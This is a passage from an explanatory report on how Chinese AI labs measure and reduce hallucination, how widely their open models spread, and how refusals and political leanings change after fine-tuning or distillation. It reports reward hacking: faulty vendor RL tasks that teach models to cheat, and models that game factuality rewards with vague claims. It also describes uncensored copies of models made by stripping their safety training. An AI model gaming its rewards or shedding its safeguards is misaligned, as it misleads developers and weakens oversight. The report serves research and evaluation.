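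CMLKevin and Sun also describe a commercial channel that isn't visible in the public libraries. Chinese labs buy some of their reinforcement learning tasks from domestic data vendors, and the two organisers say many of these tasks are unreliable. If a vendor sells the same faulty task to several labs, their models could learn the same way of cheating even if the labs never share code.

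## How Chinese developers measure and reduce hallucination

Training libraries report loss and reward, but a model can improve on both while inventing more facts, so developers need separate tests for hallucination. Chinese universities and companies have built many of these tests since 2023. A basic difference among them is how they score a model that says "I don't know".

### Four benchmarks

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), from Renmin University of China, was one of the first large tests of hallucination. It measures how well models can identify which of 35,000 English examples contain hallucinations. For 30,000 of them, ChatGPT wrote two false answers to an existing question, dialogue or summarising task, then chose the more plausible one. If the right answer was U.S. Highway 60, for example, the false one might be U.S. Highway 70. The other 5,000 are ChatGPT's replies to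 ordinary requests, with the false or unverifiable parts marked by people.

People found hallucinations in 19.5% of those ChatGPT replies. The team kept only the requests on which ChatGPT's answers varied most, so this isn't its normal rate. When ChatGPT was tested on spotting hallucinations, it was right about 62.6% of the question-answering examples and 79.4% of the ordinary replies. A program that always answered "no hallucination" would have scored 80.5% on the ordinary replies, because that share of them contained none.

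Recognising false statements is also a different skill from avoiding them. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2023), at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested the second skill in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* by having models answer questions. Their benchmark, HalluQA, has 450 questions in Chinese. A little over half are misleading, such as "What tree is on the moon?" In Chinese legend an osmanthus grows there, and many models repeat this as fact. The rest test knowledge, and the team kept only those that ChatGPT and an in-house model each got wrong in at least three of five attempts.

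GPT-4 marks the answers against a list of correct ones, and it agreed with human markers about 93% of the time. Of 24 models, 18 gave hallucination-free answers to fewer than half the questions. The scores are low partly because the questions were chosen from those that models had already failed.

In *UHGEval*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2023) collected errors that models made without being tricked. They gave five Chinese models the openings of news stories from 2015 to 2017 and let them continue freely. From the three most fluent continuations of each story, they kept the one whose keywords matched the rest of the article least. GPT-4 then checked each keyword against the article, and people checked GPT-4's work. This reduced 17,714 candidates to 5,141 continuations with confirmed hallucinations. In news full of numbers, 31% of the keywords were false, compared with 25–26% in other news.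 The test has models judge continuations, choose between them and write their own.

Chinese SimpleQA is the simplest of the four to run and has spread furthest among developers. OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in English, in October 2024. A month later, *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented a Chinese version with 3,000 questions, made by Alibaba's shopping division. A language model wrote 10,000 questions from sources such as Wikipedia, and the team dropped any that four strong models all answered correctly. After automatic checks with search engines, two people independently answered each remaining question, citing at least two web pages.

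Each question had to have only one correct answer, and that answer could not change over time. "In what year did Zhu Qizhen ascend to the throne?" did not qualify because Zhu, a Ming emperor, took the throne twice, in 1435 and 1457. An automatic grader marks each of a model's replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Later benchmarks need less human work or cover new kinds of input. In *C-FAITH*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Peking University used a system of AI agents to produce 60,702 test items from 1,399 documents. *See the World, Discover Knowledge* (2025) applies the short-question format to models that read images.

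### The value of "I don't know"

Suppose a model is 40% confident in an answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs nothing, guessing is worth 0.4 points on average and abstaining is worth nothing, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, guessing is worth

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times (-1) = -0.2,$$

and abstaining, at 0, is better. More generally, when an error costs $c$ points, a model should answer only if its confidence is above $c/(1+c)$. That is 50% for a cost of one point and 75% for a cost of three. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that most benchmarks charge nothing for errors and so reward models for guessing.

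HalluQA also counts a refusal as a hallucination, except when the question has no answer, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to measure what each model knows. Chinese SimpleQA penalizes refusals less. Its main score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The last column of this table instead shows a score that subtracts a point for every error.

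| Model | Correct (%) | Not attempted (%) | Incorrect (%) | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 63.8 | 12.2 | 24.0 | 67.9 | 39.8 |
| Doubao-pro-32k (ByteDance) | 61.9 | 10.3 | 27.8 | 65.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 1.4 | 39.3 | 59.7 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 54.1 | 5.9 | 40.0 | 55.7 | 14.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.2 | 27.4 | 26.4 | 53.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.4 | 7.1 | 44.5 | 50.2 | 3.9 |

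DeepSeek-V2.5 beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the F-score but scores lower when each error subtracts a point. Claude left more than a quarter of the questions unanswered and made far fewer mistakes. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized, and a hospital would need a heavier penalty than a quiz app.

He and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in their answers. Whenever a model stated a confidence above 50%, it was right less often than it claimed, so a developer can't simply tell it to answer only above a confidence threshold.

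### Memory and faithfulness

Chinese SimpleQA doesn't give models a source document, so it measures how well they recall facts from training, not how faithfully they follow a text. A small model that recalls few facts might still summarise a contract faithfully, while a large one might fill gaps in the contract with information from its training.

The University of Hong Kong's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025) tested both abilities in Chinese and American models. Most models were much better at staying faithful than at getting facts right. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 49 out of 100 for avoiding factual hallucinations, but o3 scored 100 for faithfulness and DeepSeek-V3 scored 80. The published faithfulness scores are all multiples of four, as they would be with 25 equally weighted questions, so a four-point gap may come from a single question. The 20-point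 gap between o3 and DeepSeek-V3 is stronger evidence of a difference in faithfulness.

Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 shows a similar split within one model. K2 answered 31.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly but scored 88.5% on FACTS Grounding, a Google test of whether long answers stick to a supplied document.

Faithfulness also varies with the task. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* (August 2026) tested whether models would make up figures that don't appear in a long document. Kimi K2.6 scored 94.6%, MiniMax M2.7 94.5%, Qwen 3.6 Plus 92.2% and GLM-5.1 87.2%, compared with 98.1% for GPT-5.5 and 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Models look much less reliable in translation, even though the source text is always at hand. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* (2025) reports that Alibaba researchers found hallucination rates from 33% to nearly 60% on a test they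 designed to be hard. Many models had hallucination rates close to zero on older translation tests.

### CAICT's evaluations

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, tests models from many companies. In 2025 it measured hallucination in fifteen models. Their rates varied widely but were all above 10%, according to a summary in the ChinAI newsletter, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The result probably comes from the round CAICT published on May 8, 2025, which ChinAI's *Abandoned?* describes as covering only hallucination. CAICT usually doesn't name the companies behind its scores, so the results put little public pressure on any one of them.

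CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, published in January 2026, gives hallucination rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or sound. For factual errors, the institute recommends comparing answers with authoritative sources and with a bank of standard questions and answers. For faithfulness, it recommends checking whether an answer contradicts the user's input or the earlier conversation, and whether the model interpreted the user's intent correctly.

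Hallucination rates also depend on what is counted. *HalluLens* describes two measures from HaluEval 2.0, a later benchmark from the same line of research as HaluEval: the share of statements that are false, and the share of answers containing at least one false statement. If ten answers each contain ten statements, one of them false, the rate is 10% on the first measure and 100% on the second. CAICT's term, "hallucinated output rate", suggests a share of answers, in which case its rates aren't comparable with those of a benchmark that counts statements.

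Another CAICT test from July 2025 also involved fifteen models, but it assessed the safety of coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI first concluded that CAICT was narrowing its tests to hallucination, but corrected this in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* after finding the coding results. CAICT scheduled the 2026 tests for June and July and said it would publicise the results. The announcement predates the tests, so it contains no new hallucination rates. BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* reports that a separate institute under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies in 2026 to build a rival benchmark, which will also cover hallucination.

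### Preferring the truer answer

Ordinary post-training often makes a model worse at recalling facts. He et al. compared pre-trained models with their post-trained versions and found that recall had declined in most of them. The F-score of Baichuan2-7B fell by 47% and that of Baichuan2-13B by 28%.

One remedy keeps DPO but chooses the preferred answer by its accuracy. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford and the University of North Carolina tried this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They had a model write several biographies of the same person, then split each biography into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia. A biography with eight supported claims out of ten would be preferred over one with five, without a person having to compare the two. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in answers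 to medical questions than Meta's chat version of Llama 2.

However, DPO also makes the two unsupported claims in the better biography more likely, and the five true claims in the rejected one less likely. Shanghai AI Laboratory addressed this in *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) by labelling every sentence as true or false, then excluding from the loss the false sentences in the preferred answer and the true sentences in the rejected one.

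Mask-DPO raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B on the laboratory's own factuality test from 49.2% to 77.5%, while the much larger 70B version scored 53.4%. The gain was smaller on biographies, which the training data didn't cover, from 30.3% to 39.4%. Some of what the model learned was therefore specific to the kind of question it trained on.

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024), a team from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong also removed the need for Wikipedia. Their model rates whether its own answers are true, and the team uses those ratings to build the preference pairs for DPO. This requires few resources and can work when a model has learned more than its answers usually show, but it can't correct errors that the model rates as true with high confidence.

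### Training a model to abstain

Ranking a model's own guesses can't teach it a fact it lacks, so *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023), led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, trained models to recognise when they don't know. The researchers took 8,000 trivia questions and had the model answer each one ten times. If almost all the answers were wrong, they treated the fact as unknown to the model and replaced the target answer with an admission of ignorance. Another version kept the correct answer but put a phrase before it that expressed how confident the model should be. Both versions used ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

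After training with confidence phrases, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model declined about 59% of the trivia questions it couldn't answer, but also about 11% of those it had previously got right. Its accuracy hardly changed, at about 73%. The training is useful for most purposes, but users who know the answer will find it irritating when the model declines a question it used to get right.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), led by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology with the University of Illinois, does something similar with less computing. The model answers each training question once. The researchers then add "I am sure" to the correct answer in the training data if the model was right, and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The effect seems to transfer to some degree, since models trained this way also became better at judging their own answers on tasks they hadn't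 trained on.

HalluQA, a benchmark from Fudan researchers, treats most refusals as hallucinations. In January 2024, three months after publishing it, the same researchers released *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, a paper on training models to refuse questions they don't know the answer to. Both choices make sense for their purpose, but a model trained this way would do worse on HalluQA.

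Any of the popular training libraries can run abstention training without special code. The data is harder to share. A set of "I don't know" answers built around the questions Llama 2 can't answer would train a more knowledgeable model to decline questions it could answer, and a less knowledgeable one to guess. Each developer has to test its own model and rebuild the labels, preferably after any further training that changes which questions the model can answer.

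### Correcting image descriptions

Models that describe images often mention objects that aren't there. A person or another model can check the description against the picture and find the exact words that are wrong, which gives the developer a more precise training signal than a ranking of whole answers.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's HA-DPO, published in November 2023, gave GPT-4 a detailed list of what each image contained and had it find and correct the false parts of a model's description. GPT-4 also rewrote both versions in the same style, because the model might otherwise learn to prefer GPT-4's writing style instead of the corrected facts. MiniGPT-4, an early open model, started near chance on yes-or-no questions about objects in images, so it had a lot of room to improve. After DPO on these pairs, its accuracy rose from 51.1% to 86.1%.

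For RLHF-V, researchers at Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore had people make the corrections. Suppose a model writes "a man with two dogs" and the annotator changes "two dogs" to "one dog". The pair differs only in those words. RLHF-V gives them more weight when it calculates an answer's log-probability:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p(y_t) + \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log p(y_t)\Big], \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

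where $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. The rest is ordinary DPO. With only 1,400 corrected examples and less than an hour on eight GPUs, it reduced hallucinations by 34.8%. A rival method that used 10,000 human comparisons achieved less.

RLAIF-V (2024), from much the same group, replaced the annotators with an open-weight model. The method splits a description into claims, turns each into a question such as "Is there a clock on the wall?" and has the open model answer it from the image. Descriptions with fewer rejected claims are preferred, and the process repeats with new descriptions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way mentioned nonexistent objects about 80% less often. Developers can copy this procedure without paying annotators or depending on GPT-4, although mistakes about objects that the judging model fails to detect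 will go uncorrected.

### Factual rewards

Reinforcement learning can penalize errors directly, but the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else discourages "I don't know" just as much as a false answer. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question, of which two are right, three are "I don't know" and three are wrong. With this reward, Dr. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +0.75 and every other answer −0.25.

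If a wrong answer earns −1 instead, the mean is −0.125. A right answer now has an advantage of +1.125, an abstention +0.125 and a wrong answer −0.875. The change matters even more for questions the model can't answer. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, the usual reward gives every response 0, so the model learns nothing. With the penalty, the abstentions have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong answers −0.25.

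TruthRL (September 2025), a project led by researchers at Meta, uses this three-valued reward. It produced 28.9% fewer hallucinations than reinforcement learning with the usual reward. To reduce hallucination, the Meta-led team used GRPO, an algorithm that DeepSeek invented for maths.

KnowRL (2025), from Zhejiang University, also rewards the reasoning before the answer. Ren, Qiao and colleagues noticed that a reasoning model can reach the right answer through false claims, and that rewarding only the answer reinforces those claims. They break the model's reasoning into individual facts and check each one against a collection built from Wikipedia. The reward combines the share of supported facts with the correctness of the final answer and its format. They trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, including a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both hallucinated less on tests that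 included Chinese SimpleQA and kept most of their reasoning ability.

Rewarding factual accuracy can lead to a new kind of reward hacking, since a model can raise its share of true claims by making fewer claims or vaguer ones, such as "Mozart was a composer." In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), another Meta team added rewards for detail and relevance to prevent this. Across six tests, its model's hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, while its answers became 23% more detailed.

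### Remedies outside training

Giving a model documents can help more than any of this training. In tests by He and colleagues, connecting models to a search engine, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, cut the gap between GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-3B on Chinese SimpleQA from 42.4 points to 9.3. Nearly every model with search beat GPT-4o without it. However, the benchmark suits retrieval unusually well because its makers used search engines to confirm that each answer was easy to find.

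Retrieval lets a model answer from documents rather than from memory alone, but the model can still misread them and make claims they don't support. Citations make such mistakes easier to catch. For *LongCite* (2024), Tsinghua University and Zhipu trained models to cite the supporting sentences after each statement, so that readers can check a claim without searching a long document.

Developers can also change how a model picks its words. Always choosing the most probable token gives duller text but fewer errors. In the HaluEval 2.0 experiments summarised in *HalluLens*, switching from this method to a more varied one raised hallucination from 26% to 34%. For models that describe images, Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University developed visual contrastive decoding (2023). It runs the model on both the real picture and a blurred copy, then reduces the probability of words that remain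 likely with the blurred copy, such as "fork" when the model has learned to associate forks with plates. The method needs no training but roughly doubles the computation.

At a 2025 discussion reported in Ma's *环球时报研究院邀请多位专家聚焦讨论*, CAICT's Shi Lin said that current model designs can only reduce hallucination, not eliminate it, and recommended retrieval, knowledge graphs and live fact checks.

### Does reasoning training make hallucination worse?

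DeepSeek-R1 made hallucination a public issue in early 2025. Vectara, an American company that tests how faithfully models summarise short documents, found hallucinations in 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of those by DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model. *DeepSeek与AI幻觉* (Shen and Zhang, 2025), a set of Tsinghua University slides from that February, gave an example of how persuasive hallucinations could be. When asked how banks used DeepSeek's technology, the company's model described an unnamed bank that had reduced its bad-loan rate by 4.2 percentage points.

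DeepSeek's own tests on short factual questions gave less clear results. R1 answered 30.1% of SimpleQA correctly and V3 24.9%. On Chinese SimpleQA, R1 scored 63.7% and V3 68.0%. DeepSeek attributes R1's lower score to safety training that made it refuse some questions, and says it would otherwise have scored over 70%. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, it said that hallucination had fallen by 45–50% in rewriting, summarising and reading comprehension.

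Later studies suggest that hallucination in reasoning models depends on how they are trained rather than on reasoning itself. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), led from Tsinghua University, found that models trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards generally hallucinated less on factual questions. Models hallucinated more if they were trained only by distillation, which means learning from another model's reasoning, or by reinforcement learning without fine-tuning. The finding matters for the open ecosystem because many of its small reasoning models are made purely by distillation.

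*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), from the University of Southern California, measured the effect of rewarding only right answers. The researchers gave models maths problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement learning cut the rate at which models declined to answer these problems by more than 80%, as one would expect from the arithmetic of GRPO. Making just 10% of the training data unanswerable problems restored much of the ability to decline.

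HKU's scores allow a comparison of the same models with and without extended reasoning, or "thinking":

| Model | Facts | Facts, thinking | Faithfulness | Faithfulness, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 64 | 73 | 96 | 92 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 57 | 60 | 88 | 84 |
| Qwen 3 | 51 | 55 | 76 | 76 |

HKU Business School concludes that reasoning models are better at avoiding hallucinations. For these three models, that is true of factual accuracy but not of faithfulness, where two scores fell and one stayed the same. The drops are small enough to be due to chance, but they are consistent with Vectara's finding that R1 also had trouble sticking to a document.

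In its January 2026 report, CAICT says that gains in maths and coding often come with lower factual accuracy. Its evidence is overall hallucination rates, which don't show whether stronger reasoners hallucinate more. A February result is evidence against any fixed trade-off. Z.ai's GLM-5 reasoned better than its predecessor, GLM-4.7, and also scored higher on a factual benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with −1 compared to −36. The benchmark subtracts points for errors but not for abstaining, and most of the improvement in GLM-5's score came from declining to answer more often.

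### Methods in the labs' own reports

The large labs rarely name the academic methods, but several describe rewards that work in a similar way.

| Developer | Measures against hallucination in its technical reports |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Truthfulness as a criterion for preference labels (Qwen2.5); rewards for accurate answers based on retrieved documents (Qwen3) |
| DeepSeek | Factual questions among the fine-tuning examples; helpfulness and safety rewards, but no separate factual reward (R1) |
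| Moonshot AI | A judge model that finds unsupported sentences, used as a reward (Kimi K2) |
| Z.ai | Factual errors among the faults that general reinforcement learning targets (GLM-5) |
| MiniMax | A truthfulness score based on checking separate statements (MiniMax-01) |

MiniMax's procedure is closest to the Stanford group's method of building factual preference pairs. MiniMax samples several answers, breaks them into statements, has people verify them and uses language models to turn the results into scores. Moonshot's judge checks for faithfulness instead, looking for sentences that make a factual claim without evidence in the context. This is useful for an agent that has to report accurately what its tools returned.

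Alibaba gives the best evidence of progress during training. Its Qwen3 report includes an internal test in which the model should point out a question's false premise instead of answering. Qwen3-32B scored 50.4 after reinforcement learning on reasoning, 61.3 after Alibaba taught it to switch between thinking and answering directly, and 68.1 after a final round of general reinforcement learning. The later stages covered many skills at once, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the rewards for answering accurately from retrieved documents.

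None of these reports describes using R-Tuning, *Alignment for Honesty* or KnowRL in training. A lab could still use abstention data without naming a paper, and GLM-5's behaviour suggests that Z.ai did something similar. Benchmarks have spread more visibly than methods for reducing hallucination. DeepSeek published a Chinese SimpleQA score for V3 in December 2024, a month after Alibaba's paper, and Moonshot later used the benchmark for Kimi K2. A lab can run a rival's benchmark in an afternoon, but training with a factual reward requires a reliable checker and a lot of computing power.

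The image methods are the clearest example of published research being used in released models. Tsinghua's OpenBMB community used RLHF-V and then RLAIF-V to train its MiniCPM-V models, which are small enough to run on a phone. On a standard test, 10.3% of the descriptions from a May 2024 version mentioned nonexistent objects, compared with 13.6% for GPT-4V. Several of the same researchers worked on both the methods and the models, so they didn't have to persuade another lab to adopt the methods.

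## How trained behaviour travels through model weights and model outputs

A developer who downloads a MiniCPM-V model gets the benefit of RLAIF-V without checking any image descriptions, because the training changed the model's parameters and every copy contains the changed parameters. Copies also include less welcome behaviour, such as overlong answers or refusals on certain political topics. Behaviour can pass between models that share no parameters too, when a developer trains one model on text generated by another.

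### Tuned releases and their derivatives

Labs often publish the same model in two forms. A base release has only been through pre-training, so whoever adapts it decides how it will respond to users. An instruction-tuned release, often with "Instruct" in its name, has also been through the lab's post-training. Developers who start from it keep the behaviour the lab trained into it until further training changes that behaviour.

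Most people download the tuned version of a model rather than the base version. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that by May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had 42.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 21.1 million for its base version. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 133.8 million, while its base version was outside the top ten for its size, where the tenth-ranked model had 30.2 million. The largest Llama 3.1 model is an exception, with 20.6 million downloads for the base version and 3.9 million for the tuned one.

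Besides fine-tuning a release, a developer can merge it with another model of the same architecture. The simplest way is to take a weighted average of their parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B.$$

Merging two models takes no training data. If only one of them has learned to refuse a certain request, the merged model may or may not refuse it, and its maker has to test it to find out.

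Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at 16 bits each and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Quantisation is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, but the rounding changes most parameters slightly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) found that, among the most popular models on Hugging Face, the quantised models' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Merged models accounted for only 1.3%.

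### How far the models have spread

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models from the main developers. Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European ones 163 million. One company's Qwen models account for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, and without them China would be far behind the United States.

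The Chinese share of new derivative models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Lambert and Brand calculated this share using the tag that names a model's parent. They counted only models with more than five downloads and left out copies that only convert a model for use on personal computers, so format conversions are less likely to inflate the figure. However, a model with six downloads still counts as much as one with six million.

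Longpre and colleagues found a much narrower Chinese lead. They used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, which covered 851,000 models of all kinds, including image and speech models. They counted at most one download per user per day. Among models less than a year old, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads in the final year and American developers had 15.8%.

Much of the gap between the two studies comes from how downloads are attributed. Most of the remaining downloads went to models from unaffiliated users and international online groups. Three of those groups, which mainly repackage other developers' models, had more than 22% between them. When a group like lmstudio-community quantises a Qwen model and uploads it, downloads of that version count towards the group's total rather than China's, although the model's behaviour is still largely Alibaba's work.

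Neither study counts users. On Hugging Face, any request for a model's files can register as a download, including requests from automated software tests. vLLM's testing system, for example, keeps downloading an old 125-million-parameter model that hardly anyone uses. Download counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers, and downloads from ModelScope aren't included.

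Small models gain most from automated downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. To compare like with like, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-placed model of similar size at the same age:

$$\mathrm{RAM}(m,t) = \frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}.$$

Here $D$ is the model's downloads $t$ days after release, and $C_{10}$ is the tenth-highest figure for its size class $b$. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 1. Chinese models are therefore less dominant among large models than the totals suggest.

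OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, measures use more directly by counting the tokens they process. Chinese models' share of its open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months. However, the figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month, and Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter's customers too unusual to represent users in general.

Scientific papers offer a check that doesn't depend on any platform. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for model names and trained classifiers to separate models that researchers had used from those they had only mentioned. Among papers that used a single model family in the first half of 2026, 44.0% used an open-weight one, and 60.5% of those used a Chinese family. Chinese open-weight families therefore accounted for about 27% of all single-family papers, compared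 with 44.2% for OpenAI's GPT models.

Much of this use is in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no observed link to China. These estimates are uncertain because country data were missing for about 60% of that year's single-family Qwen papers.

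| Measure | Source | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading language models | Lambert and Brand | To March 2026 | 56% |
| New derivatives of those models | Lambert and Brand | February 2026 | 70% |
| Tokens from leading open models on OpenRouter | Lambert and Brand | January 2026 | 72.7% |
| Downloads of recent models of every kind | Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% |
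| Open-weight use in single-family papers | Dunivin | January to June 2026 | 60.5% |

### Refusals after fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises a loss computed only on the new examples. That loss does not penalise the model for losing refusals it learned earlier, so even harmless training can weaken them. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports this effect in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Both models were substantially less safe after training on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, though training on harmful examples did more damage.

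*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which training on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. A filter that looks for toxic text won't catch these examples. The effect also depends on which harmless examples a developer picks, as *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes, so two developers who adapt the same model for the same job could end up with models that differ considerably in what they refuse.

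Some of LLaMA Factory's tutorials cover medical models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares several medical models with the models they were built from. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than the originals, while UltraMedical was consistently safer. Specialising a model therefore doesn't have to make it less safe, but a developer who tests only medical accuracy won't notice if it does.

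A single before-and-after comparison may be unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the country's AI safety institute, recommends repeating both the fine-tuning and the safety test several times. The arithmetic result also comes from American models. Qwen models are trained with the same kind of loss function, so they probably refuse less often after fine-tuning too, but the size of the drop could differ.

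People can also remove safety training from open weights on purpose, and volunteers publish altered copies of popular models. Some labs limit what they release for this reason, but no lab can recall weights that others have already downloaded.

### Political answers after adaptation

A model that no longer refuses still has opinions. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a community version that someone had altered to stop it refusing. Ko, who is a member of Taiwan's legislature as well as an academic, showed the models pairs of opposing statements and measured how likely they were to agree with each. Most pairs were about Taiwan's status, with one statement matching Taipei's position and the other Beijing's. The score is the average difference:

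$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[P_i(\text{yes} \mid \text{Taipei's side}) - P_i(\text{yes} \mid \text{Beijing's side})\Big].$$

Scores range from −1 for a model whose answers always favour Beijing to +1 for one whose answers always favour Taipei. A model that answers yes to everything scores 0, so answering more questions doesn't by itself change the score.

The altered Qwen no longer refused any question about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and its scores rose by 0.21 to 0.34. But it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, whether the question was in English, simplified Chinese or the traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. It also kept using Beijing's official names for the events of 1989. Removing the refusals exposed answers that the model had learned separately.

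These positions are defaults that users can change. When Ko put a four-sentence instruction before the questions, the altered Qwen scored between +0.93 and +0.97. Ko tested copies of the models compressed to about two bits per parameter, so political leanings can evidently be strong in heavily quantised models. Ko didn't test the full-size originals, so it's unclear whether compression strengthened or weakened those leanings.

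Some refusals come from filters that a company applies to questions and answers in its online service, and these filters aren't included when someone downloads the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign political requests but only 18% of requests involving claims critical of China. Some of that gap may come from the provider's filters. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) finds that Chinese models are more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about another country. Open-weight models show this gap too, which suggests that at least part of it comes from the weights, though the experiments couldn't separate the effects of the weights from those of the filters.

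The evidence is clearer for DeepSeek's R1, because people who ran it on their own machines still got the refusals. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected questions on topics that Chinese censors had removed from the internet. The team dropped any that an OpenAI or Llama model flagged as harmful, then kept the 10,030 that R1 would not answer properly. In 97% of these cases R1 gave a stock answer praising China or its government's position, and in the rest it refused outright. When the team translated the questions, R1 did the same for 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

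They then put the same questions to related models.

| Model | Connection to R1 | Refusals and set pieces |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | None needed | 100%, by selection |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General model that contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen model that learned from R1's outputs | 0.30% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama model that learned from R1's outputs | 0.15% |
| R1-1776 | R1 after retraining by the American company Perplexity | 0% |

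The table measures only overlap with R1's refusals, so a model with little overlap could still avoid other questions. Even so, R1's behaviour had almost disappeared from the models trained on its outputs. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions an earlier study that found much more censorship in the distilled Qwen models on similar topics. Different definitions may partly explain the gap. Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock answers, but not fluent answers that left out important facts.

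Perplexity's version is also rare evidence of how such retraining affects accuracy. The company trained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, and the resulting model, R1-1776, answered every question in the test. But when the researchers could also get an answer from the original R1, GPT-4.1 judged R1's answer more accurate in 58% of comparisons, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The judges were language models and may have made mistakes. Still, the result is what one would expect if training a model to answer questions on a subject didn't also teach it the facts.

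### How outputs carry behaviour

Distillation originally meant teaching a small model to match a larger one's probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the word now usually means training on a stronger model's answers. The difference affects what the student can learn. With access to the teacher's probabilities, a developer can minimise

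$$-\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to each possible next token $v$. Someone who has only the teacher's text uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the tokens that the teacher happened to choose. Suppose the teacher gives "1435" a probability of 60% and "1457" a probability of 40%. The first method passes on the doubt. From a single written answer, the student learns only that the year was 1435.

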